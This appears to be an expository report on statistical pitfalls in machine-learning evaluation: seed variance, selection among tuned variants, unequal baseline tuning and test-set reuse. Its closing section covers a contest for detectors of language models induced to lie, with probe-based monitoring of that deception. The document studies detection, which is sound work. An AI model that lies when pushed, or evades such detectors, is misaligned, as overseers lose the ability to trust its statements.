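In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It generates its own training data, so small early differences can grow. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The example shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does, since this is one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. The test also averages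 over successive points on the learning curves, which are not independent.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how often a small number of training runs gives misleading results. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median score across games. Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, but the confidence intervals for the medians became narrow only with 50 to 100. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. Using few runs also biased the median. For one algorithm, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median score by 0.03, when its lead over a rival was 0.08.

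Few research groups can train a model 100 times, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging the middle half of the scores, which varies less than the median, and reporting a bootstrap confidence interval. They found that this interval is too narrow with only three runs.

Adding training runs narrows the interval for the average result, but the spread between runs stays the same. The interval therefore does not measure how much single runs differ, as Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and even the range of one standard deviation around the average did not include the failures. A researcher comparing two detection methods needs the interval for the average difference, but a developer who will train and deploy a single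 detector needs the spread, including the worst runs.

### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Most detectors learn from labelled examples, and Tanaka and Mahmood found that the results of this kind of training vary much less than those of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on a small dataset can be an exception. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four tasks. They changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. The standard deviation of the scores was between 0.06 and 0.10 on the three small datasets and 0.003 on the large one. Part of the spread came from runs that failed to learn and did little better than always giving the more common answer.

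On RTE, changing either source alone gave a standard deviation of about 0.067, and changing both gave 0.069. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given 0.094. A single small change seems to be enough to cause nearly all the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern in training a 300-million-parameter language model, though with only five runs per condition.

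Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst differed significantly on every task. But they selected that pair from the 300 possible pairs of 25 seeds, and only two of their eight p-values remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for that choice.

### Running the same language model again

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so its answers change from run to run even without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on a set of 30 questions and by up to 13 on a set of 40. The paper describes swings of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the true standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions cannot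 exceed about 9 points. The largest standard deviation in its results for that set is 8.9 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the difference between the highest and lowest runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation "prediction noise" and distinguishes it from sampling error, which it calls "data noise." More runs reduce only the prediction noise. Semantic entropy and other sampling-based detectors have both kinds of noise.

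Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, averaging ten runs on the smaller sets. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the retest, the first OpenRS model scored 28.9% on the 30-question set, and the model it started from scored 28.7%. Based on the printed standard deviations, the 95% interval for this difference is about −4.6 to 5.0 points, so the retest rules out a gain of 10 points on those questions but not a gain of 4.

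The paper's opening figure overstates how easily chance could explain the improvements, because it compares them with the spread of the original model's single runs, and averages of ten runs vary much less. DeepScaleR, another retested model, gained 8.3 points, more than three standard errors, and Hochlehnert and colleagues confirm that its improvement held across benchmarks.

Moving one model to a different computing cluster also changed its accuracy by up to 8 points. Turning off random token selection does not fully solve the problem. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), only about 47% of the answers generated this way were identical when the researchers reran the model.

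### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Models trained with different seeds can differ in accuracy on one test set even if none of them is better overall. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

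The networks were almost equally good, but each got different borderline images wrong. Jordan calculated the variance the scores would have if errors on different images were independent, and subtracted it from the observed variance. The remainder is an estimate of how much accuracy would vary on unlimited fresh images. This estimated variance was a twentieth of the variance on the test set, and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. Jordan's follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), used 10,000 runs per setting and again found much less variance on fresh data, at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

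For classifiers with two classes, Jordan derives that if all seeds are equally good, the variance in accuracy between them is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. The derivation assumes that if 30% of the runs call an example positive, it has a 30% chance of being positive. A detector that gets 10% of 500 prompts wrong would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, even with no real difference in quality. The ordinary sampling error of its accuracy is 1.3 points, which already includes this variation.

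An interval computed on one trained detector therefore leaves out only the differences between trained models that would persist on fresh data. Adding the whole spread between seeds to that interval would count some of the noise twice. If the spread is clearly larger than the sampling error, the trained models must really differ. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the variation between seeds was roughly twice the usual error bar, too large to come from the test set alone. A smaller spread could come from real differences or from sampling error, and Jordan's split into halves can help tell which.

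Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and distribution shift. Training was unstable for the larger version of BERT, which Dodge and colleagues used. Its scores had a standard deviation across runs of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on fresh data, so some runs really were better. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Under distribution shift, image classifiers trained on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches, compared with 0.034 on fresh photographs.

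### What varies in a detector

A regularised linear probe trained on fixed data gives almost the same result with every random seed. Regularisation penalises large weights, which gives the training problem a single best solution that can be reached from any starting point. Jordan's linear image classifier varied by less than 0.01 percentage points between runs. A difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the average activations of one class from those of the other, has no random start. Running either probe with five seeds on one split will give a tiny error bar, but this does not measure how the method would perform with other training data.

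The training examples, the layer and any reference set can still change the result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built difference-of-means probes from six training sets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and kept the best for each set. The exact layer may matter little, since *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that AUC was roughly level across the upper 40–60% of each network. The fitting method mattered more in that study. For one style of writing, difference-of-means probes beat logistic regression by an average of 0.07. Detectors with a reference set are sensitive to its contents. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the set used by a jailbreak detector, which ranks known attacks and harmless prompts by their distance from a new prompt.

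Neural probes and fine-tuned models do vary with the seed. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports on probes that find uncertain passages in a model's answers, and *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) on models fine-tuned to judge whether they know an answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) covers probes for correct answers, with seeds that also change the data split:

| Work | What changed | Runs | Spread in AUC |
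|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Judge* | Initial weights of a small neural probe | 5 | 0.003–0.014 |
| *SpanUQ* | Training seed, same test set | 5 | 0.005–0.017 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Fine-tuning seed, same test set | 3 or 4 | 0.008–0.009 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Data split | 3 | Below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models |

If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, their scores from single runs will differ by more than 0.028 about 5% of the time. Averaging five runs of each method lowers that threshold to about 0.012. Many published gains are between 0.012 and 0.028.

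The accuracy of fine-tuned text classifiers can vary widely between training runs. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an average accuracy of 0.697 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across ten seeds. On another dataset, the standard deviation was 0.022. If a new detector is compared with only one run of such a baseline, it may come out ahead because that run happened to score low.

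Detector performance also varies more under distribution shift. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that the standard deviation of AUC rose to about 0.20 for two of the models when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another. With that much variation, a single run cannot show whether a probe generalizes to new data.

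## How much of a gain comes from tuning and selection?

Suppose researchers try 50 settings for a new detector but run the baseline only with its default settings. The new detector can then score higher for two reasons, even if it is no better. Some of the 50 settings may suit the data better than the default settings, and the baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning. Other settings score well only by luck on the examples used to choose among them. A fresh test set removes the gain from luck but not the gain from extra tuning, which can be detected only by tuning the baseline equally.

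### The best of k equally good variants

Suppose researchers score k equally good variants on the test set and report the best one. Measure each variant's error in standard errors, and let Φ(x) be the chance that a normally distributed error falls below x. If the errors are independent, all k fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᵏ. The average of the largest error is then

E(k) = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

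where φ is the normal density. Inside the integral, one variant has error x, any of the k could be that variant, and the other k − 1 fall below it. E(k) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. At the standard error of 0.017 from the earlier 250-per-class example, selection alone adds about 0.026 for ten variants and 0.038 for fifty.

Variants of one detector are rarely independent, because they share a design and the same test examples. If every pair of AUCs has correlation r, part of the error raises or lowers all the variants together and doesn't affect which one wins. The part specific to each variant has a standard deviation of √(1 − r) standard errors, so the expected inflation is √(1 − r) × E(k) × SE:

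| Variants tried | Inflation, r = 0 | Inflation, r = 0.5 | Inflation, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.019 |

An ordinary significance test does not correct for this selection. A single variant that is only as good as the baseline will show a significant lead on 2.5% of test sets. The best of ten such variants will show one on about 14%, and the best of fifty on about 32%. These rates are the same at any r if the baseline is as correlated with the variants as they are with one another, because correlation reduces the lead needed for significance by the same factor as it reduces the inflation.

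In practice, some settings really are better than others. Suppose the true AUCs of 50 settings have a standard deviation of 0.02, and r is 0.5. The winner will score about 0.052 above the average setting, of which 0.039 is real and 0.014 is luck. Choosing the setting on validation data and reporting its score on test data removes the 0.014. The 0.039 remains, and it will look like part of the new method's gain if the baseline was left at an average setting.

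The same arithmetic applies to public rankings. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, let companies test variants privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice and found that testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. The formula gives the same result if the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Whether the winner deserves its rank depends on how much of that spread comes from differences in quality rather than chance.

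Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much accuracy a model gains from being selected on the test set. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five datasets, with 30 settings per search. From each set of 30 they picked one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set. Picking by test accuracy added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on photographs and 1.3 to 2.8 on RTE, the small text dataset. Of the 40 design-dataset pairs, 18 changed rank when one design at a time was picked by test accuracy, but only 2 did when all designs were.

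Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 designs. That comparison is too generous because averaging several runs reduces the noise between them but not the inflation, which always raises scores. Even mild inflation could matter when designs score closely, and on RTE the third- and fourth-ranked designs were only 0.18 points apart.

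### When someone tunes the baseline

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in four fields retested older methods after tuning them properly. Much of the reported progress over those methods shrank or disappeared.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned an old language-modelling method, the LSTM (1997), and two newer network designs, all at the same size. They compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard dataset, a large LSTM from 2014 had scored 78.4 and one of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network, 65.4. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, the highway network 62.2, and the other newer design, which a computer search had found, 59.7. The LSTM also scored best on a second dataset. On a third, the tuned models fell slightly short of the best published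 result, probably because they trained for less time.

Melis and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials to tune one LSTM, so the best scores could have been partly luck. To check, they retrained the winning settings from new seeds. The original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored more than three standard deviations better than average, so the search had mostly found settings that really were good.

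The evidence that tuning explains the differences between image generators is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They concluded that most of the seven could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any consistently beat a design from the original GAN paper. But on photographs of faces, the best design had an average error score of 30.0 over repeated training runs, compared with 55.0 for the original. One newer design, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on one of them. Lucic and colleagues also chose the winning settings by their scores on the test set. They have stronger evidence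 that a worse method can beat a better one if it has a larger tuning budget.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce 7. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven after each simple method was tuned over 35 settings. The seventh beat the simple methods by 10–20%, and on some measures beat a tuned linear model by up to 5%. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reports that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

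This critique is also unbalanced, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran a new search for the simple methods' settings but mostly kept the published settings for the neural ones. Their choice of comparison methods was flexible too. On one set of film ratings, a neural method clearly beat all the simple ones, with a hit rate of 0.549 against 0.492 for the best of them. They then added a linear model, which scored 0.559. They had a fair reason, since researchers had used that dataset for decades and strong older methods existed for it, but adding comparison methods until one wins is still a form of selection.

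Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind close together. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most had copied poor baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the baseline well themselves. They gave each objective 50 rounds of tuning and averaged ten training runs. The contrastive loss came first on bird photographs, at 68.1%. It scored 81.8% on cars, compared with 85.5% for the best newer objective, and 73.1% on products, compared with 76.2%. The confidence intervals were mostly narrower than half a point either way, so the gains of three to four points on cars and products are real. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as relatively flat, which is fair compared with the published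 claims but understates those gains.

### Recent cases

Unequal tuning is still common. LoRA adapts a language model efficiently by training small added matrices instead of all its weights, and researchers have proposed many variants meant to improve it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on these variants used a single fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants. The best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but the peak scores were within 1–2% of one another.

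*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how comparing methods at one fixed setting can create a gain. At one very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on mathematics problems and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. A paper that tested only that rate could have reported an 11-point improvement. Over the full range of learning rates, however, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most of the variants.

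Some reported gains shrink but remain when the methods being compared are tuned equally well. Several new optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, reportedly trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A concurrent benchmark also found the original claims too large but ranked the alternatives differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute to differences in batch size and tuning.

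How much accuracy a baseline loses without tuning also varies by dataset. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), researchers lightly tuned a network that simulates physical systems. Across datasets, the published errors for networks of this type ranged from 0.9 to more than 75 times the tuned error. The researchers didn't conclude whether the network beats convolutional ones, because those had received little tuning.

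### Plotting the score against the budget

Readers can judge a comparison better if they know how each method's score grew with tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve for this, which researchers can draw from trials they have already run. It gives the expected best validation score after n random trials:

Expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

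The sum runs over the observed scores v. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, so its nth power is the chance that all n trials scored v or less. Subtracting the chance that all n scored below v gives the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose five trials gave AUCs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86. For n = 1, the formula gives the mean, 0.816. For n = 2, the five scores get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 0.831. For n = 5, it is 0.849.

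*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased. It tends to be too low because the formula can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Averaging over the ten distinct pairs in the example gives 0.835 instead of 0.831. A follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, since a small bias can matter less than a large variance.

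In *Show Your Work*, the curves for two models cross on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. The same method can also reveal unequal tuning budgets in older papers. Dodge and colleagues reran the models from a paper that had introduced a dataset and a new model, and estimated how many random trials each model would need to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed 2 trials and the new model needed 20. This suggests that the new model was tuned more, though the original paper did not describe its tuning.

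Few papers gave readers enough information to check how much of a gain came from tuning. Of 50 papers drawn at random from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. A comparison can be unfair even when each method gets the same number of trials, because researchers know good ranges for familiar methods, and a wide, badly placed range can waste most of the trials.

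### Choices open to a detector's author

Detectors are cheap to vary. Once a language model's activations are on disk, fitting another linear probe may take seconds. The main choices are:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any one layer, or a combination |
| Token pooling | Last token, average over tokens, highest-scoring token |
| Regularisation | Several strengths of penalty on large weights |
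| Sign of the score | Whether a high value means "hallucinated" or "correct" |
| Prompt wording | Different instructions to the model or judge |
| Label threshold | How similar an answer must be to the reference to count as correct |
| Datasets shown | All those tested, or some of them |

Combining 32 layers, three kinds of pooling, four penalties, two signs, three prompts and three label thresholds gives 6,912 possible detectors, not counting the choice of dataset. Most will give nearly the same scores, which limits how much selecting the best one inflates the result. But even if all were equally good and their measured AUCs had a pairwise correlation of 0.95, the highest would exceed the true AUC by about 0.014 on a test set with 250 examples per class.

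Choosing the sign of a score after seeing the test labels has a different effect, because reversing the score turns an AUC of A into 1 − A. A detector with an AUC of 0.35 on a new dataset is worse than guessing, but a researcher who picks the sign separately for each dataset would report 0.65. The researcher has to fix the sign on training data, because a user with unlabelled text can't know when to reverse the score.

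Raising the label threshold relabels some answers from correct to hallucinated, which changes the test for every method. Authors who compare several thresholds and publish the one where their method has the widest lead are selecting for a larger gain, even if they never change the detector.

### Choosing the datasets

Selecting datasets can reorder methods without any tuning. Dehghani and colleagues found six different winners among the 70 four-task subsets of SuperGLUE. The top three was even less stable, with nearly 60 of the subsets giving a different one. The same researchers also examined Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long inputs. Its five tasks had four different winners. Of the four versions they list with one task left out, two had a different winner from the full benchmark.

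Some of this instability is expected when many models are closely matched, and the analysis does not separate sampling error from real differences between tasks. Either can produce a misleading average. Suppose a new detector is no better than its baseline overall, but its lead varies across 12 datasets with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its average lead on the six most favourable datasets would be about 0.022.

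Dehghani and colleagues warn that this is easiest in fields without an agreed set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 papers and counted more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two of the papers.

### AUCs just above round numbers

Selection is hard to detect in a single paper, but it can show up across thousands. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They excluded the limits of confidence intervals, sorted the remaining values into bins 0.01 wide, and compared the counts with a smooth curve. There were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below.

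Medical authors often use these numbers as grades, with "excellent" starting at 0.8, for example. Nothing about patients or diseases would make an AUC of 0.81 much more common than one of 0.79. Some researchers probably reanalysed their data until they passed a threshold, or reported only the models that passed. White and colleagues excluded values with only one decimal place, so rounding to 0.8 can't explain the jump. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which accepts negative results, so editors' preferences are unlikely to be the only cause.

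We cannot tell from the counts which values are inflated. An author who mentions an AUC in the abstract only when it looks good is reporting selectively, but the AUC itself may be accurate.

None of the detector papers and benchmarks described so far includes a comparable count, and the medical figures can't substitute for one. Detector researchers also have a different goal, which is mostly to beat the previous best method. A useful count would therefore collect the differences between new detectors and their strongest baselines and look for a jump in their number just above zero. A jump would still be hard to interpret, because researchers may abandon methods that lose.

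### Exploration and confirmation

Developers can reasonably defend trying several versions of a new method. Nobody knows in advance which layer or pooling rule will suit a new kind of detector, and the first version may fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Older methods have already benefited from years of tuning by other people, so allowing only one attempt per method would favour them. Dehghani and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, where a completely new approach starts at a disadvantage against carefully tuned rivals.

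Researchers can still explore freely if they confirm the result on separate data. With 500 labelled examples per class, 50 equally good variants and a correlation of 0.5, using all the examples both to choose the winner and to report its AUC inflates that AUC by about 0.020. Choosing on half the examples and reporting on the other half removes this inflation, but raises the standard error of the gain over the baseline from 0.012 to 0.017.

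Testing on separate data doesn't correct for unequal tuning, so the baseline needs to be tuned as much as the new method, on the same half of the data. Musgrave and colleagues tuned every objective for the same 50 rounds on the first half of the image classes, then measured accuracy on the second half. Earlier papers had reported results on those test classes for years, so this design could not remove any influence those results had on which methods people invented.

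## Does repeated use of the same test set inflate scores?

Repeated use of the same test set can inflate scores, and for a test set of a few hundred examples, the theoretical bounds on this inflation are too loose to be useful. Researchers have looked for it in image classification and prediction contests and found very little. But most of those test sets had thousands of examples, and detector test sets are often much smaller.

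The best-of-k calculation assumed that all the variants existed before anyone saw a score. Research on a new detector usually goes in a loop instead:

1. The researcher tests a detector and sees its score.
2. The researcher changes something, such as the layer or the prompt, and tests again on the same examples.
3. If the score rises, the change stays. Some changes improve the detector, and others only happen to suit these examples.
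4. The next version builds on everything kept so far, so the lucky changes accumulate.

### What theory guarantees

The guarantee is easiest to work out for accuracy, which is an average over independent examples. For one model and n test examples, the chance that measured accuracy misses true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For k models fixed in advance, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

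ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

With 400 examples, ε is 0.068 for one model and 0.108 for 290 models. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so ε grows slowly as a researcher tests more of them.

If each model depends on earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every model that the researcher might have built. Accuracy on 400 examples can take 401 values, and the 26th model may depend on 25 earlier scores, so there are about 401²⁵ possible models. Using this number in place of k raises ε to 0.44. The bound then guarantees only that true accuracy lies within 44 points of the measured figure, which is too wide to be useful. In general, when models depend on earlier scores, the bound grows with √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of √(log k / n).

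Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that shows the weak bound is not just a flaw in the proof. Someone who has never read the prompts submits 101 random lists of yes/no verdicts, reverses every list that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each list is slightly better than chance on these particular examples, and the vote adds up the advantages:

| Test examples | Best of the 101 random lists | Majority vote after reversals | Accuracy on fresh examples |
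|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 53% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 51% | 51% | 50% |

Both columns use the same 101 scores. Picking the best list gains 6 points on 400 examples, and using the scores to build a new list gains 16. Ranking the examples by how many lists flag them would also give an AUC of about 0.71. No honest researcher works like this, so the table shows how much feedback can inflate scores, not how much it usually does.

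### Leaderboards that reveal less

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit what each test reveals. The researcher can use the training data freely but can access the test data only through a procedure that compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores agree to within a tolerance, the procedure returns the training score, so the researcher learns nothing about the test set except that the two scores are close. If they disagree, it returns the test score with a little random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times.

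In one demonstration, the labels were random, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A researcher who used an ordinary test set to choose among 10,000 useless features got a classifier that scored about 63% on that same set. With a reusable version of the test set, the reported score was about 50%.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it shows the old best. With a margin of 0.01, a team's best accuracy can rise at most 100 times however often it submits, and from every other submission the team learns only that it didn't beat its best by the margin. The worst-case error then grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so the number of submissions again affects it only through a logarithm. The attack above fails because the leaderboard doesn't show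 the scores of most random lists. Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets the margin from the standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the old best.

Both methods work less well on small test sets. The tolerance has to exceed the sampling error, or the procedure will keep flagging disagreements that are only noise. With 400 examples and an accuracy near 50%, one standard error is 2.5 points, so a leaderboard with a large enough tolerance would hide most of the gains that detector papers report.

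### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, image researchers had been reporting results on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original instructions to collect about 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

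A drop in scores on new images does not by itself show adaptive overfitting. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the order of the models largely held. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models' gains should have shrunk on the new images rather than grown.

The more likely cause was distribution shift. Recht and colleagues asked several people whether each candidate image showed a given object, then used the answers to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. The main version matched the old test in how often people agreed with the labels, and accuracy fell by about 12 points. On a version with the highest-agreement images, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. A modest change in how researchers select images can therefore change accuracy by more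 than the whole supposed effect of reuse.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the rebuilt test also had a statistical flaw. Its images were matched on agreement among a few annotators, which is a noisy measure. When an image's measured agreement was high, chance had probably raised it, so the new images were harder than the matching suggested. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Reuse could explain some of that remainder, but so could any other difference between the sets.

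Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a cleaner test. Its contests usually split one pool of data into a public part, on which teams see their scores during the contest, and a private part that decides the final ranking. A random split makes distribution shift between the two parts unlikely. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants had good reason to avoid overfitting, since they knew the private part would decide the prizes, and Kaggle normally limits them to a few submissions a day.

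### Similar models do less damage

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for these results. If two classifiers are each right on 75% of images and their errors are independent, both will be right on 56% of images and both wrong on 6%, so they will match on 62%. ImageNet models matched much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, as did models from large tuning searches. When a new model gives nearly the same answers as the last one, its score adds little information about the test set, and choosing the highest-scoring model favors lucky models less. Mania and colleagues proved a tighter error bound that accounts for this similarity.

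Chatbot Arena users vote on new conversations, so no test set is reused, but private testing there still inflates scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. It also described how companies can adapt their models to Arena, which even unlimited votes can't prevent. Companies whose models appear in more conversations collect more examples of what users ask, and in one experiment, training on such data raised performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. The improvement on those questions is real, but it may not carry over to others.

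### From thousands of images to hundreds of answers

Similarity between models should also limit how much reusing a test set inflates detector scores, at least when researchers try one linear probe after another on the same activations. The effect is weaker when they combine a probe with a text-only judge, because the two make different mistakes.

The small size of the test sets is the larger problem. The sampling error of a score on 400 examples is five times that on 10,000, so picking the best of the same number of detectors inflates its score five times as much. If researchers had scored 50 equally good detectors on the 204 or so TruthfulQA answers in PALE's test, with a correlation of 0.5 between their AUCs, the best AUC would have been about 0.056 too high. That is nearly twice PALE's lead over HaloScope. Research groups often draw their own test questions from TruthfulQA's 817, which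 weakens the effect, but they still draw from the same small pool.

The image and Kaggle studies therefore give some reason to trust rankings on large test sets, but less reason to trust a lead of 0.02 on a few hundred answers.

### Aletheia's Quest

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 allowed far more feedback than Kaggle usually does. Cadenza Labs ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers run large open models remotely and read their activations. Thirty teams signed up to compete for a share of $50,000, and 19 submitted detectors. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversations, question the suspect model further and use a weaker model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also access the suspect model's internals. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when nothing pushed it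 to lie.

Teams could submit every 30 minutes during the main phase. The public leaderboard used two datasets, Iris and Notus, with answers from three model families. Each 400-row dataset had to be scored within half an hour. The leaderboard ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then by AUC.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both tracks for most of the month and published an account of its work. Two researchers, with coding agents doing much of the implementation, produced about 290 detector modules and tried them on 27 datasets. Most of these trials did not use the leaderboard. By the end of the second week, the team had made 26 submissions and its balanced accuracy had reached 0.87, up from 0.71 in the first week. It says most of its submissions tested hypotheses written down beforehand. This is good practice, but the next design still draws on information about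 the test rows.

Iris offered little room for progress, because the organisers' own judge already had an AUC of 0.961 on it:

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

One of the team's submissions had already reached 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus in the second week. EleutherAI found that two submissions near this ceiling could differ by a few thousandths on the leaderboard yet behave very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception, so it stopped using such gaps to choose between methods.

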